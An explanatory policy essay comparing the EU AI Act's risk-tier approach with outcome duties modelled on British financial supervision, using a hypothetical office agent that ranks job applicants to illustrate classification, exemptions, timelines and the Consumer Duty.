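# Risk tiers and outcome duties in the regulation of general-purpose and agentic AI: lessons from financial supervision

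## Two ways to regulate AI, and why finance is the comparison

Lawmakers can regulate how firms build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. The first is to sort AI systems into risk tiers, defined mainly by what a system is for, and give each tier its own list of duties. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, works this way. The second is to place an outcome duty on the firm, which must bring about or prevent a stated result but chooses how to do so. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) puts European data protection law and British financial regulation in this second group. The study came from Queen Mary University of London, with funding from Microsoft. There are also other models. *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy* (King, Cohen and colleagues) arranges them from command-and-control,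 the strictest, to self-regulation. Performance-based regulation, which closely resembles the outcome duty, is next to command-and-control.

The choice between risk tiers and outcome duties has become harder with general-purpose AI, because its uses can change long after release. Financial supervisors have used both approaches long enough to see each go wrong.

### One office agent under two designs

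Suppose a company licenses an office agent, AI software that can read mail, open files, use calendars and carry out an instruction over many steps. The company wants it for scheduling, including scheduling job interviews. Some months later, a manager with too many job applications to read tells the agent to read them all and rank the candidates. The agent does so, although nobody has bought, installed or updated anything since the company licensed it.

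Under a tier system, an AI tool's classification depends heavily on what its supplier says it is for. A tool that ranks job candidates falls in the EU's high-risk tier, the most heavily regulated of the permitted tiers, while one that only arranges interviews can be exempt, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the official guidance. That guidance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is a non-binding draft, but it shows how the rules would be applied to an agent. If the supplier's manuals, contracts and advertising present the agent as fit for all kinds of office work and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk from the day it goes on sale. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service will not help a supplier whose marketing promotes them.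 If the supplier really did confine the agent to scheduling, a company that gives it a new purpose may take on the supplier's legal duties. It is unclear whether a single typed instruction is enough to do that, and the Commission is preparing separate guidance on the point.

Under an outcome duty, the regulator starts with what happened to the applicants. Suppose an employer must not let unlawful discrimination decide who gets an interview. That duty applies both when the agent only keeps calendars and when it ranks applicants, so nobody has to reclassify the agent. But the regulator has to show that particular people lost out for a forbidden reason, and may learn of it only if one of them complains. If the ranking happens to be fair, the employer has not breached the duty, however careless the manager was. Under the tier system, an equally fair ranking could still be a breach, because nobody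 had put the agent through the steps that the high-risk tier requires.

### Models, systems and the firms that handle them

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other firms can build into their own products. The language models behind chatbots are the usual example. A model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's guidance for firms. The legal definition of an AI system, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) explains.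 The office agent therefore falls under one chapter of the Act and the model inside it under another.

"Agent" has no legal definition. The Commission describes an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts on it. It says an agent will typically count as an AI system with a general-purpose model inside, so the ordinary rules for both apply. Reed and colleagues describe more exactly what is new. A person sets the goal, and the agent chooses the means and revises them as it goes. The agent can use software tools and other AIs, and it acts directly on outside systems, such as by making a booking or a payment without waiting for approval. They call the person's part goal autonomy and the agent's part solution autonomy. In the office example, the manager chose the goal, a ranked list, and left the agent to decide whether to mark people down for gaps in employment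 and whether to look them up online.

Such a product usually involves several firms. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The laboratory that trained the model and the software house that turned it into an office agent are both providers, while the company with the vacancy is the deployer. (Reed and colleagues call the software house the "deployer" and the company with the vacancy the "user".) The applicants played no part in developing or deploying the system.

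Each of these parties knows different things, which causes much of the legal trouble. The laboratory knows its model's common failures but not that a manager is about to use it to rank forty people. The employer knows what it wants done but may not know about the failures. The firm in the middle adapts the model, and is often smaller and less technically able than the laboratory. Reed and colleagues conclude that a law which puts the whole burden on any one party will make it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. This objection applies both to tier law, which puts most of the burden on a provider that cannot watch how the model is used, and to an outcome duty on the employer, which cannot see into the model.

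Rules also differ in timing. Some duties apply before release. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must have risk management, record-keeping, data controls and human oversight in place, and must enter the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider must also decide on the tier at this stage, whether or not anyone is using the system yet. Liability applies after harm has happened, when a regulator fines a firm or a court orders it to pay.

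Risk tiers are only loosely tied to duties before release, and outcome duties to liability after harm. Laws that use risk tiers also provide for monitoring and penalties after release. A regulator can enforce an outcome duty before anyone is harmed by asking a firm to show how it knows that its customers are getting the result the law requires, as financial supervisors routinely do.

### What a financial supervisor does

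A supervisor oversees the same firms continuously, whereas a court deals only with the case in front of it. The supervisor decides who may enter the business, collects figures, reviews internal controls, orders changes, and fines firms or bars individuals when they break the rules. It may also run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive several bad events at once.

Financial supervision has two parts. Prudential supervision checks whether a firm has enough capital and sound enough controls to survive its losses. Conduct supervision checks how the firm treats its customers. A solvent bank can still sell people insurance they will never be able to claim on, and treating customers well does not guarantee that a bank will survive.

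In Britain a single body, the Financial Services Authority, did both jobs for more than a decade, until the government broke it up in 2013 in response to the financial crisis of 2007–8. *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Davies and Smakman, 2024), describes how its successors divide the work. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises conduct, as well as the soundness of firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority doesn't cover. Above both, a Bank of England committee monitors risks to the financial system as a whole and can, for instance, limit the share of risky mortgages that banks take on.

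### The case for the comparison

Finance is a useful comparison mainly because its supervisors have tried both designs, including on some of the same firms. British supervisors relied on broad principles before 2008, and again, in altered form, afterwards. International rules on bank capital sort a bank's assets into fixed categories, each with its own percentage, which is in effect a tier system.

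The two fields also have structural similarities. *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a paper for the OECD by Philipp Paech and Cohen, identifies six challenges they share, from gaps in supervisors' information to international co-ordination. Paech, a professor of financial law at the London School of Economics, puts most weight on three of them in a shorter account, *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*.

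One is speed. Financial products changed faster than legislators could rewrite the rules for them, and AI is changing faster still. The EU, for example, amended the Act in July 2026, before the high-risk duties had applied, and the duties for uses such as recruitment will now start in December 2027. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards that firms need for compliance were not ready. The standards were due in April 2025, and the first appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

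Supervisors also knew less than the firms they supervised. Paech writes that before 2008 some $60 trillion of bank-like business took place almost entirely out of regulators' sight, in firms that were not legally banks. AI regulators face a similar gap when a supplier discloses little about how its system works. The problem may be worse with AI, because a bank could generally have explained its position if a supervisor had known what to ask, whereas the supplier of an agent often cannot explain why the agent acted as it did. Reed and colleagues add that one breach by an agent gives little indication of whether the agent will repeat it, which removes one of the main ways that supervisors learn.

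Like banking, AI also crosses national borders. Banks operated in several countries, but national supervisors could not oversee their operations abroad. Similarly, an employer in Dublin may be using an agent from one country built on a model from another.

Problems can also spread between firms. In 2008, losses spread between institutions that had lent to each other. With AI, problems are more likely to spread through a shared supplier. Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may settle on the same behaviour without any firm planning it. For example, if many employers screen applicants with office agents built on one model, those agents could all rank the same applicant near the bottom.

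AI regulators will therefore probably face problems that financial supervisors would recognise. This does not settle which design copes better, a question Paech did not set out to answer. His main conclusion is that good supervision costs a lot of money. The evidence is also a set of case studies, eighteen according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026), taken from the financial crisis and the digital finance that followed. Case studies can explain how something went wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

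Davies and Smakman also examine the regulation of medicines, which in one respect is closer than finance to the AI Act, because the Act grew out of EU product-safety law. A drug company must prove that a product is safe and works before selling it, using trials that measure outcomes chosen in advance. This suits a product with a known use but not the office agent, because a trial of its scheduling would have revealed little about its ranking. Financial supervisors mostly watch firms and what they do from year to year, which is the more useful precedent for a system whose uses change.

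### Where the comparison is weak

Financial losses can be measured in money. A supervisor can add a bad loan to a fraud and compare the total with the bank's capital, because all three are sums in pounds. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and there is no agreed way to add up the harm to applicants whom an agent wrongly ranked last. Under risk tiers, a regulator needs some measure of harm to decide which tier a use belongs in. The lack of an agreed measure probably matters more under outcome duties, because the regulator needs one to decide whether there has been a breach at all.

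Financial firms also need a licence. British law bars anyone from carrying on specified financial business without authorisation or an exemption, so the supervisor has a list of the firms it is responsible for and can threaten to remove a firm from it. The EU has no general licence for supplying AI. While drafting the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. Authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, but they have to find it first, and the provider initially decides whether it belongs in the high-risk tier.

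Paech himself raises a third difficulty. After 2008 financial supervisors could agree that they wanted stability, while governments regulating digital firms disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and technical work will not settle those disagreements. He is right about prudential supervision, but conduct supervision has always had several aims. The Financial Conduct Authority has to protect consumers, keep markets honest and promote competition, and it has a secondary objective of supporting economic growth. Since outcome duties fit conduct supervision best, the lack of one shared aim is a smaller obstacle to the comparison than it first appears.

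These differences affect how much an AI regulator can learn from any one episode in finance. Financial supervisors can withdraw licences and read balance sheets. If a design failed even with those powers, it is unlikely to do better for an AI regulator that has neither, unless the cause was peculiar to banking, such as depositors all demanding their money on the same day. A success in finance is weaker evidence, because it may have depended on the licences or the balance sheets.

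### Three tests

Enforceability is whether a regulator can find and prove a breach with the staff, data and powers it has. For the office agent, the regulator would use sales material and usage records to prove a breach under a tier system, and the pattern of who was rejected and why to prove one under an outcome duty.

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the legal form, label or location of an activity to escape a rule without changing the risk. A supplier that renamed candidate ranking "inbox sorting" and changed nothing else would be attempting it. Preventing arbitrage can conflict with making rules enforceable, because an exact rule makes a breach easier to prove but also lets a firm see exactly what the rule doesn't cover.

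Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts towards the industry's interest and away from the public's, with or without bribery. Under a tier system, the main chance for firms to influence the rules comes while officials are deciding which uses to list and what to exempt. An outcome duty leaves more to the supervisor's later judgement about whether a firm has done enough, which is often made in meetings that no outsider attends.

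## Risk tiers: how the law sorts AI systems by use

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. The Act bans some uses outright. A system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products, or if its use is on a list of sensitive uses and no exemption applies. Some of the remaining systems carry transparency duties, but most carry almost no duties. Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the wording in force since July 2026.

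### Banned uses

Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

Even in this tier, legality does not always depend on a system's purpose. A system that uses deceptive techniques is illegal if it distorts people's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, whether that distortion is its aim or only its effect. The newest bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one that lacks adequate safeguards and from which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.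 A ban based on intended purpose alone would have missed general-purpose tools, because no provider of a general image generator would state such a purpose in its manual. The strictest tier in the Act therefore contains something close to an outcome duty.

### Routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6(1) covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws listed in the Act. Such a system is high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. AI that helps to control a surgical robot is an example. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed this category. It explains that the old definition of "safety component" risked covering more systems than the danger justified. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety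 component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Article 6(2) deals with uses, which Annex III of the Act lists under eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III names particular uses within each of these areas, and the list is exhaustive, so a system is not high-risk just because it operates in one of them. The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of similar software that the list treats differently. A program that matches people to vacancies is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to decide whom to put forward, but a similar program that works for a job-seeker and shows the results to nobody else is not on the list. Software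 that scores a person's creditworthiness is on the list, while software that scores only companies is not. Adding a human reviewer does not take a use off the list, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for.

### The exemptions, and the exception for profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if the system is meant for one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level. It may improve work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text. It may look for patterns or anomalies in past decisions, such as a teacher's grading, provided it does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as indexing files that somebody will later assess. The law exempts these jobs because the system does not materially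 influence the decision. A provider whose system meets one of the conditions does not have to assess separately how much risk remains.

These exemptions do not apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks a firm's hiring decisions for departures from its usual pattern. Such a tool could normally qualify for an exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

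A provider that claims an exemption must still write down its reasons before release and register the system in the EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider, and they can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### Transparency duties and the remainder

Article 50 imposes transparency duties for some systems below the high-risk tier. For example, a customer-service chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, and providers must mark synthetic content. The Commission treats these duties as a separate level of risk, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, follow other legal scholars in not doing so. This is why some accounts of the Act describe three tiers and others four.

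All other systems are minimal-risk, and the Act only encourages their providers to adopt voluntary codes. One general duty remains, on how well staff understand the AI they work with. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure, as best they could, that staff understood it sufficiently. Now they have to "take measures to support" that understanding. Legislators thus replaced a weak outcome duty with a process duty, partly because they thought the old one was too heavy for small firms.

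### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. It must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, add what it learns from monitoring the system after release, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

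Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The remaining articles cover technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must then demonstrate, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets all these requirements.

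Most of these are process duties, but several contain standards that a provider has to interpret much as it would interpret a principle. The Act does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable, and Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's original impact assessment or later guidelines. A provider can therefore tell fairly precisely from the tier whether it has to act, but it is much harder to tell when it has done enough.

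### How the list can change

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether people can avoid depending on its results, whether the harm is reversible, and how much benefit the system brings. It can remove a use that no longer poses any significant risk if overall protection does not fall. The Act also provides for a yearly review of the list.

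These powers make the list easier to change than a statute that only legislators could amend, but the Commission cannot add a ninth area. If agents began to cause serious harm outside the eight areas, such as in private correspondence, Parliament and the Council would have to change the law.

### A separate system for general-purpose models

The Act classifies general-purpose models by capability rather than intended purpose. The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, so that a failure could do damage across the EU market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must evaluate these models,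 assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

A laboratory can count the operations, so the threshold is easy to apply, but it is a rough proxy for how dangerous a model is. The danger also depends on how well the laboratory trained the model and what people connect it to, and some smaller models outperform larger ones.

The law classifies a product by its use, whatever the class of the model it runs on. A calendar tool can run on a model far above the threshold and still be exempt from the high-risk duties, while a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk even if its model is small.

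### The timetable and the 2026 postponement

The Act applies in stages. The dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline and the European Commission's draft guidelines.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking content from some systems already on sale) |
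| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

According to the signed regulation, Parliament voted for the postponement on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the regulation is the more reliable source. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July and it took effect three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. That was six days before the duties for Annex III uses would have begun.

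The legislators' main reasons for the delay were that the standards were late and that national governments had been slow to set up their authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. The harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical steps, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The one standard published in October 2026 covers quality management within the provider's organisation. As of 21 October the others were still in development, including those on risk management, bias, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, which correspond most closely to Articles 9 to 15.

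The high-risk rules apply to systems already on sale before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

### Colorado's high-risk category

Colorado passed a law with its own high-risk category in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The original law put developers and deployers of high-risk systems under a broad duty of reasonable care and required yearly impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops both. It covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about people, and mainly requires disclosure and record-keeping. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with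 penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, and cites as signs of them the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay. Colorado kept a tiered approach, since it still decides whom to regulate by how a tool is used. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the state dropped an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty was the part of the old law closest to an outcome duty.

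### The office agent at launch

The category of the office agent that schedules interviews depends on the recruitment entry in Annex III, because the agent is neither a banned system nor part of a product covered by safety law.

If the provider sells the agent only for arranging interviews, it can claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. The Commission's example is a system that compares calendars, proposes times, sends reminders and passes on requests for things like a sign-language interpreter. The provider must record its reasons and register the agent, but the high-risk duties do not apply.

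An agent marketed for general office work would not qualify for any exemption if it ranks applicants, because ranking them means evaluating them as people, which is profiling. The provider also could not claim an exemption for the scheduling function alone, because the Commission treats an agent's linked components as a single system when together they serve a high-risk purpose.

Whether a calendar tool is high-risk can depend on small differences in what it schedules. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI* notes that the Commission treats algorithms for scheduling staff shifts as presumptively high-risk. An agent sold for both booking interviews and drawing up the staff rota would probably be high-risk, even though its provider could truthfully call it a calendar tool.

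### Does use predict harm?

The case for tiers starts from the claim that a system's intended use is a good guide to the harm it may do. Some of that harm cannot be remedied afterwards, so the law has to act before release. Firms can take the right precautions in time only if they know which ones the law requires.

The claim that use predicts harm is strongest for products with one purpose. Anyone can see, without inspecting the software, that a tool that ranks job candidates can deprive someone of a livelihood and that a spelling checker for job advertisements almost certainly cannot. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's internal design is a poor guide to which laws apply to it. They look instead to the field in which the agent works, the kind of actions it takes, and whose rights it affects. Annex III captures the field well and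 usually the people affected, but it captures the actions less well. An agent that can only draft an email and an agent that can send one may fall in the same category.

Some legal scholars object that the list is not based on risk. The Commission admitted when it proposed the Act that it had little robust evidence of harm from AI, and neither the Act nor the accompanying documents explain how the drafters chose the eight areas. A closed list also initially catches trivial tools because of the field they are used in, leaving their providers to prove that they are harmless, and it misses some dangerous ones, such as health software that gives bad advice but does not count as a medical device. Because the duty to manage risks applies only to systems already in the high-risk tier, the Act does not require anyone to look for serious risks outside it. These critics would prefer to classify each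 system individually, using evidence and weighing its benefits against its dangers.

The exemptions reduce the problem of trivial tools, but the point about missed risks is hard to answer. The Commission can extend the list, yet no one has a duty to produce the evidence that would prompt an extension. The demand to weigh benefits is more doubtful, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. On a rights-based view, an employer either has or has not discriminated against an applicant, and faster hiring for everyone else does not make up for discrimination. Gasiola and colleagues report that several scholars consider it contradictory even to measure the value of a fundamental right. This objection also applies to the Act's own language of risk, but it supports a fixed list over a case-by-case calculation. A provider cannot escape a fixed list by arguing that its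 product does more good than harm.

A calculation would also need a formula, but the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity without saying how to combine them. Suppose severity runs from 1 to 100. One tool misfiles one application in ten, with a severity of 1. Another wrongly excludes one candidate in a thousand, with a severity of 100. Multiplying probability by severity gives both tools a score of 0.1. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity first, which would make the tool that excludes candidates riskier. They also warn that providers left to choose their own method could pick one that puts their product in a lower tier, which they call "risk hacking".

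### Irreparable harm and fair notice

Some harm from the listed uses cannot be undone. A job applicant whom a faulty system ranks at the bottom may never find out, and by the time anyone notices the error, someone else has the job. Harm from other listed uses is less clearly permanent. For example, a lender that wrongly refuses a loan can often reconsider within days. The Commission cannot take this difference into account when deciding whether to add a use, because the Act says that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This rule is a defensible choice about whom to protect, not a finding about how often such harm can be undone.

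Irreparable harm is a reason to act before release, but a legislature could do that without tiers. It could require every provider to test for serious harm, or license providers as it licenses banks. Tiers cost less because they limit expensive precautions to a minority of systems. That saving is worthwhile only if the list picks out the right systems, so this part of the argument depends on the claim that use predicts harm.

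The claim about notice has had a harder test, because the Act has already had to give firms notice. Because of Annex III, a firm that sells software for ranking job candidates has known since 2024 that it would be in the high-risk tier. But the Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, and it issued only a draft, in May. The draft has more than 140 pages on Annex III, many of them about phrases such as "materially influence" that work like principles. Even once the guidelines are final, the EU's Court of Justice could overrule the Commission's interpretation. Firms therefore knew roughly which tier they were in, but six days before the tier's requirements were originally due to apply, they still had no official standard for meeting them.

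Supporters of tiers can fairly reply that lateness is not a flaw in the design. Once the standards exist, a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply before it sells anything, which is a firmer assurance than a general instruction to avoid harm. But officials and standards bodies have to work out the details first, and for AI they have so far taken longer than the legislators allowed.

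## Outcome duties: what a firm is required to achieve

An outcome duty leaves the method to the firm, so a legislature can impose one without waiting for technical standards. The legislature still has to decide how exact the wording should be, what counts as the result, and whether a firm that tried hard and failed has broken the law. It can answer these three questions separately and in almost any combination, though debates about "principles-based" or "outcome-based" regulation often treat them as a single question.

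### Four distinctions

Rules are more precise than principles. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. A process duty requires a firm to carry out certain steps, while an outcome duty requires it to bring about a certain result. Almost nothing excuses a failure under a strict duty, but a firm that owes only reasonable care can defend itself by showing that it behaved sensibly. A regulator can measure outputs, which are things an organisation produces and can count, such as replies to complaints, or outcomes, which are the effects on the people the law is meant to protect.

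The table gives an AI example of each. The last row contains measures a regulator might use for the office agent, and the other examples come from actual laws.

| What differs | One kind | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Rule: notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10^25 operations | Principle: reduce a high-risk system's remaining risk to an acceptable level |
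| What the firm must do | Process duty: keep a high-risk system's logs | Outcome duty: make an automated vehicle at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver (Britain's standard for approval) |
| What excuses failure | Strict duty: answer for unlawful use of personal data, even if an AI chose that use | Reasonable care: take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (Colorado's original law, since replaced) |
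| What the regulator measures | Output: the share of rankings that a person reviewed | Outcome: whether applicants lost interviews for unlawful reasons |

An outcome duty can be as exact as any rule, as when a regulator sets train companies numerical targets for delays. A duty can also be strict without requiring a particular result. Reed and colleagues read Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers deployers of high-risk systems, as mostly a set of care duties, such as providing competent oversight. The one absolute duty they find in it is to suspend the system when there is reason to think it presents a risk. A deployer that does so has met that duty even if someone has already suffered harm.

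A principle is easily mistaken for an outcome duty. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, describes a case against Citigroup. Five of its traders in London built a program that placed sell orders on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds, bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, and disrupted some markets for days. No detailed rule forbade this, because no rule-writer had imagined it. In 2005 the Financial Services Authority fined the bank £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million in profit, relying only on two broad principles that required due care and adequate risk management. Although the damage to the markets prompted the case, Citigroup breached the principles through carelessness.

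Wording any kind of duty involves trade-offs. Black, Hopper and Band (2007), in *Making a success of Principles-based regulation*, compare three ways of telling a broker to carry out customers' orders promptly. A rule that small orders must go through within one business day is certain and easy to apply, but a broker can avoid it by bundling orders, and some customers would do better by waiting. A principle that the broker must treat customers fairly fits the purpose and is hard to evade, but it is certain only if the broker, the regulator and any tribunal agree on what fairness means. A long rule full of definitions and exceptions can fit the purpose better than the one-day limit, but it is hard to apply and leaves new gaps. Black prefers principles with detailed rules beneath them where firms need them.

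### Rulebooks and supervisors

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, also distinguishes what a rulebook looks like from how supervisors behave. In formal principles-based regulation, broad principles organise the rulebook and guide how everything else in it is read. Such a rulebook can still be long, as the Financial Services Authority's was, with eleven principles and several thousand pages of rules and guidance.

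Substantive principles-based regulation is a way of working that, according to Black, has five features. Supervisors and firms work out what a provision means by repeatedly discussing its purpose, not just by parsing its words. Enforcement is responsive, so the supervisor negotiates first and applies heavier penalties if the firm does not improve. Supervisors focus on results. Firms help decide what the law requires of them. Finally, supervisors deliberately rely on firms' internal controls and check whether those controls would catch a problem.

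A supervisor can have any of these features without the others, and without principles in the rulebook. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 but never brought it into force, and its securities commission changed its methods anyway. Conversely, a regulator with principles in its rulebook can interpret them so rigidly that firms end up ticking boxes (Black 2010, *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*).

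The distinction matters for AI because a legislature directly controls only the form. It can easily write "prevent unlawful discrimination" into a statute, but the duty will work as intended only if the authority has staff who can discuss a ranking system with the firm that built it, and who know when to stop discussing and impose a penalty. Black argues that if a regulator punishes every small misjudgement, however, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and those rules will replace the principles. Regulators can also rely only so far on firms' internal controls, because firms design them mainly to protect their profits.

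### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty combines most of these elements. It took effect in July 2023 for products still on sale and in July 2024 for those no longer sold. Campaigners had wanted a statutory duty of care, and in 2021 Parliament required the Authority to consult on one. The Authority instead wrote a layered set of rules.

At the top is Principle 12: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Retail customers are broadly consumers and some small businesses. Three cross-cutting rules explain what this means in all of a firm's dealings with them. The firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules then cover four outcomes:

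- products and services, which the firm must design for the needs of an identified group of customers
- price and value, meaning that the price must be reasonable for the benefits
- consumer understanding, meaning that communications must equip customers to make informed decisions in time
- consumer support, meaning that customers must not meet unreasonable obstacles when they want to claim, complain, switch or cancel

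Most of this resembles the six goals of an earlier British programme, Treating Customers Fairly, although none of those six mentioned price.

The rules also set the standard for judging a firm, which is what the Authority could reasonably expect of a prudent firm carrying on the same activity for the same kind of product, given the needs and characteristics of the customers. The firm must monitor its customers' outcomes regularly, check whether some groups do worse than others, and act on what it finds. Its board must review a report on the results at least once a year.

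A bank might sell insurance that covers a borrower's loan repayments if the borrower loses work. Under a process duty, the regulator might check that the bank gave customers a document listing the exclusions. The Consumer Duty requires the bank to consider whether the policy suits the people buying it, some of whom may be self-employed and unable to claim. The bank must also consider whether buyers understand the exclusions and whether the price is reasonable. A very low share of premiums paid out in claims would be a warning sign, even if every customer had signed for the document.

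### An outcome duty or a duty of care?

The Consumer Duty is mainly a duty of care, although it sets out four "outcomes". A firm must "act to deliver" good outcomes but does not have to guarantee them. It must avoid the harm it can foresee, and the Authority compares its conduct with that of a prudent firm, much as a court would in a negligence case. If an investor understood the risks of a fund and lost money in it, the firm has not necessarily broken any rule.

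Ordinary negligence law does not normally require a firm to look for people it may have harmed, but the Consumer Duty does. A firm can therefore break the rules by failing to monitor, before any customer loses money. This monitoring requirement is a process duty, and it is the part of the Duty that an AI regulator could copy most directly. The employer with the office agent would have to keep checking who was getting interviews, however well the agent had done in its first month.

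Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They argue that the two regimes they class as outcome-based, British financial regulation and European data protection law, are less strict in practice than in theory, where the reason for a failure is irrelevant. Regulators publish guidance, and they state or imply in their enforcement policies that a firm which followed it will only have to put things right for the future. In practice, firms must mainly set up systems for managing risk. Because no such system can prevent every failure, regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. Reed and colleagues conclude that the resulting standard is "due diligence", which is rather higher than reasonable care but some way short of an absolute duty.

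Data protection is the better of their two cases. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for doing so lawfully and must demonstrate that it has. Choosing to let an agent make those decisions is itself a decision about how to process the data. Regulators have held organisations to this. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority rejected its argument that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem lay in a poorly understood model.

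Their account of softening explains penalties better than it explains breaches. The British data protection regulator's policy, which they quote, gives credit to organisations that report themselves but keeps the strongest powers available for serious cases. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), holding that an authority can fine an organisation under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement. An order to stop the processing does not require fault. This division is sensible for an agent that ranks job applicants unlawfully, because the regulator could have it switched off at once and address fault later.

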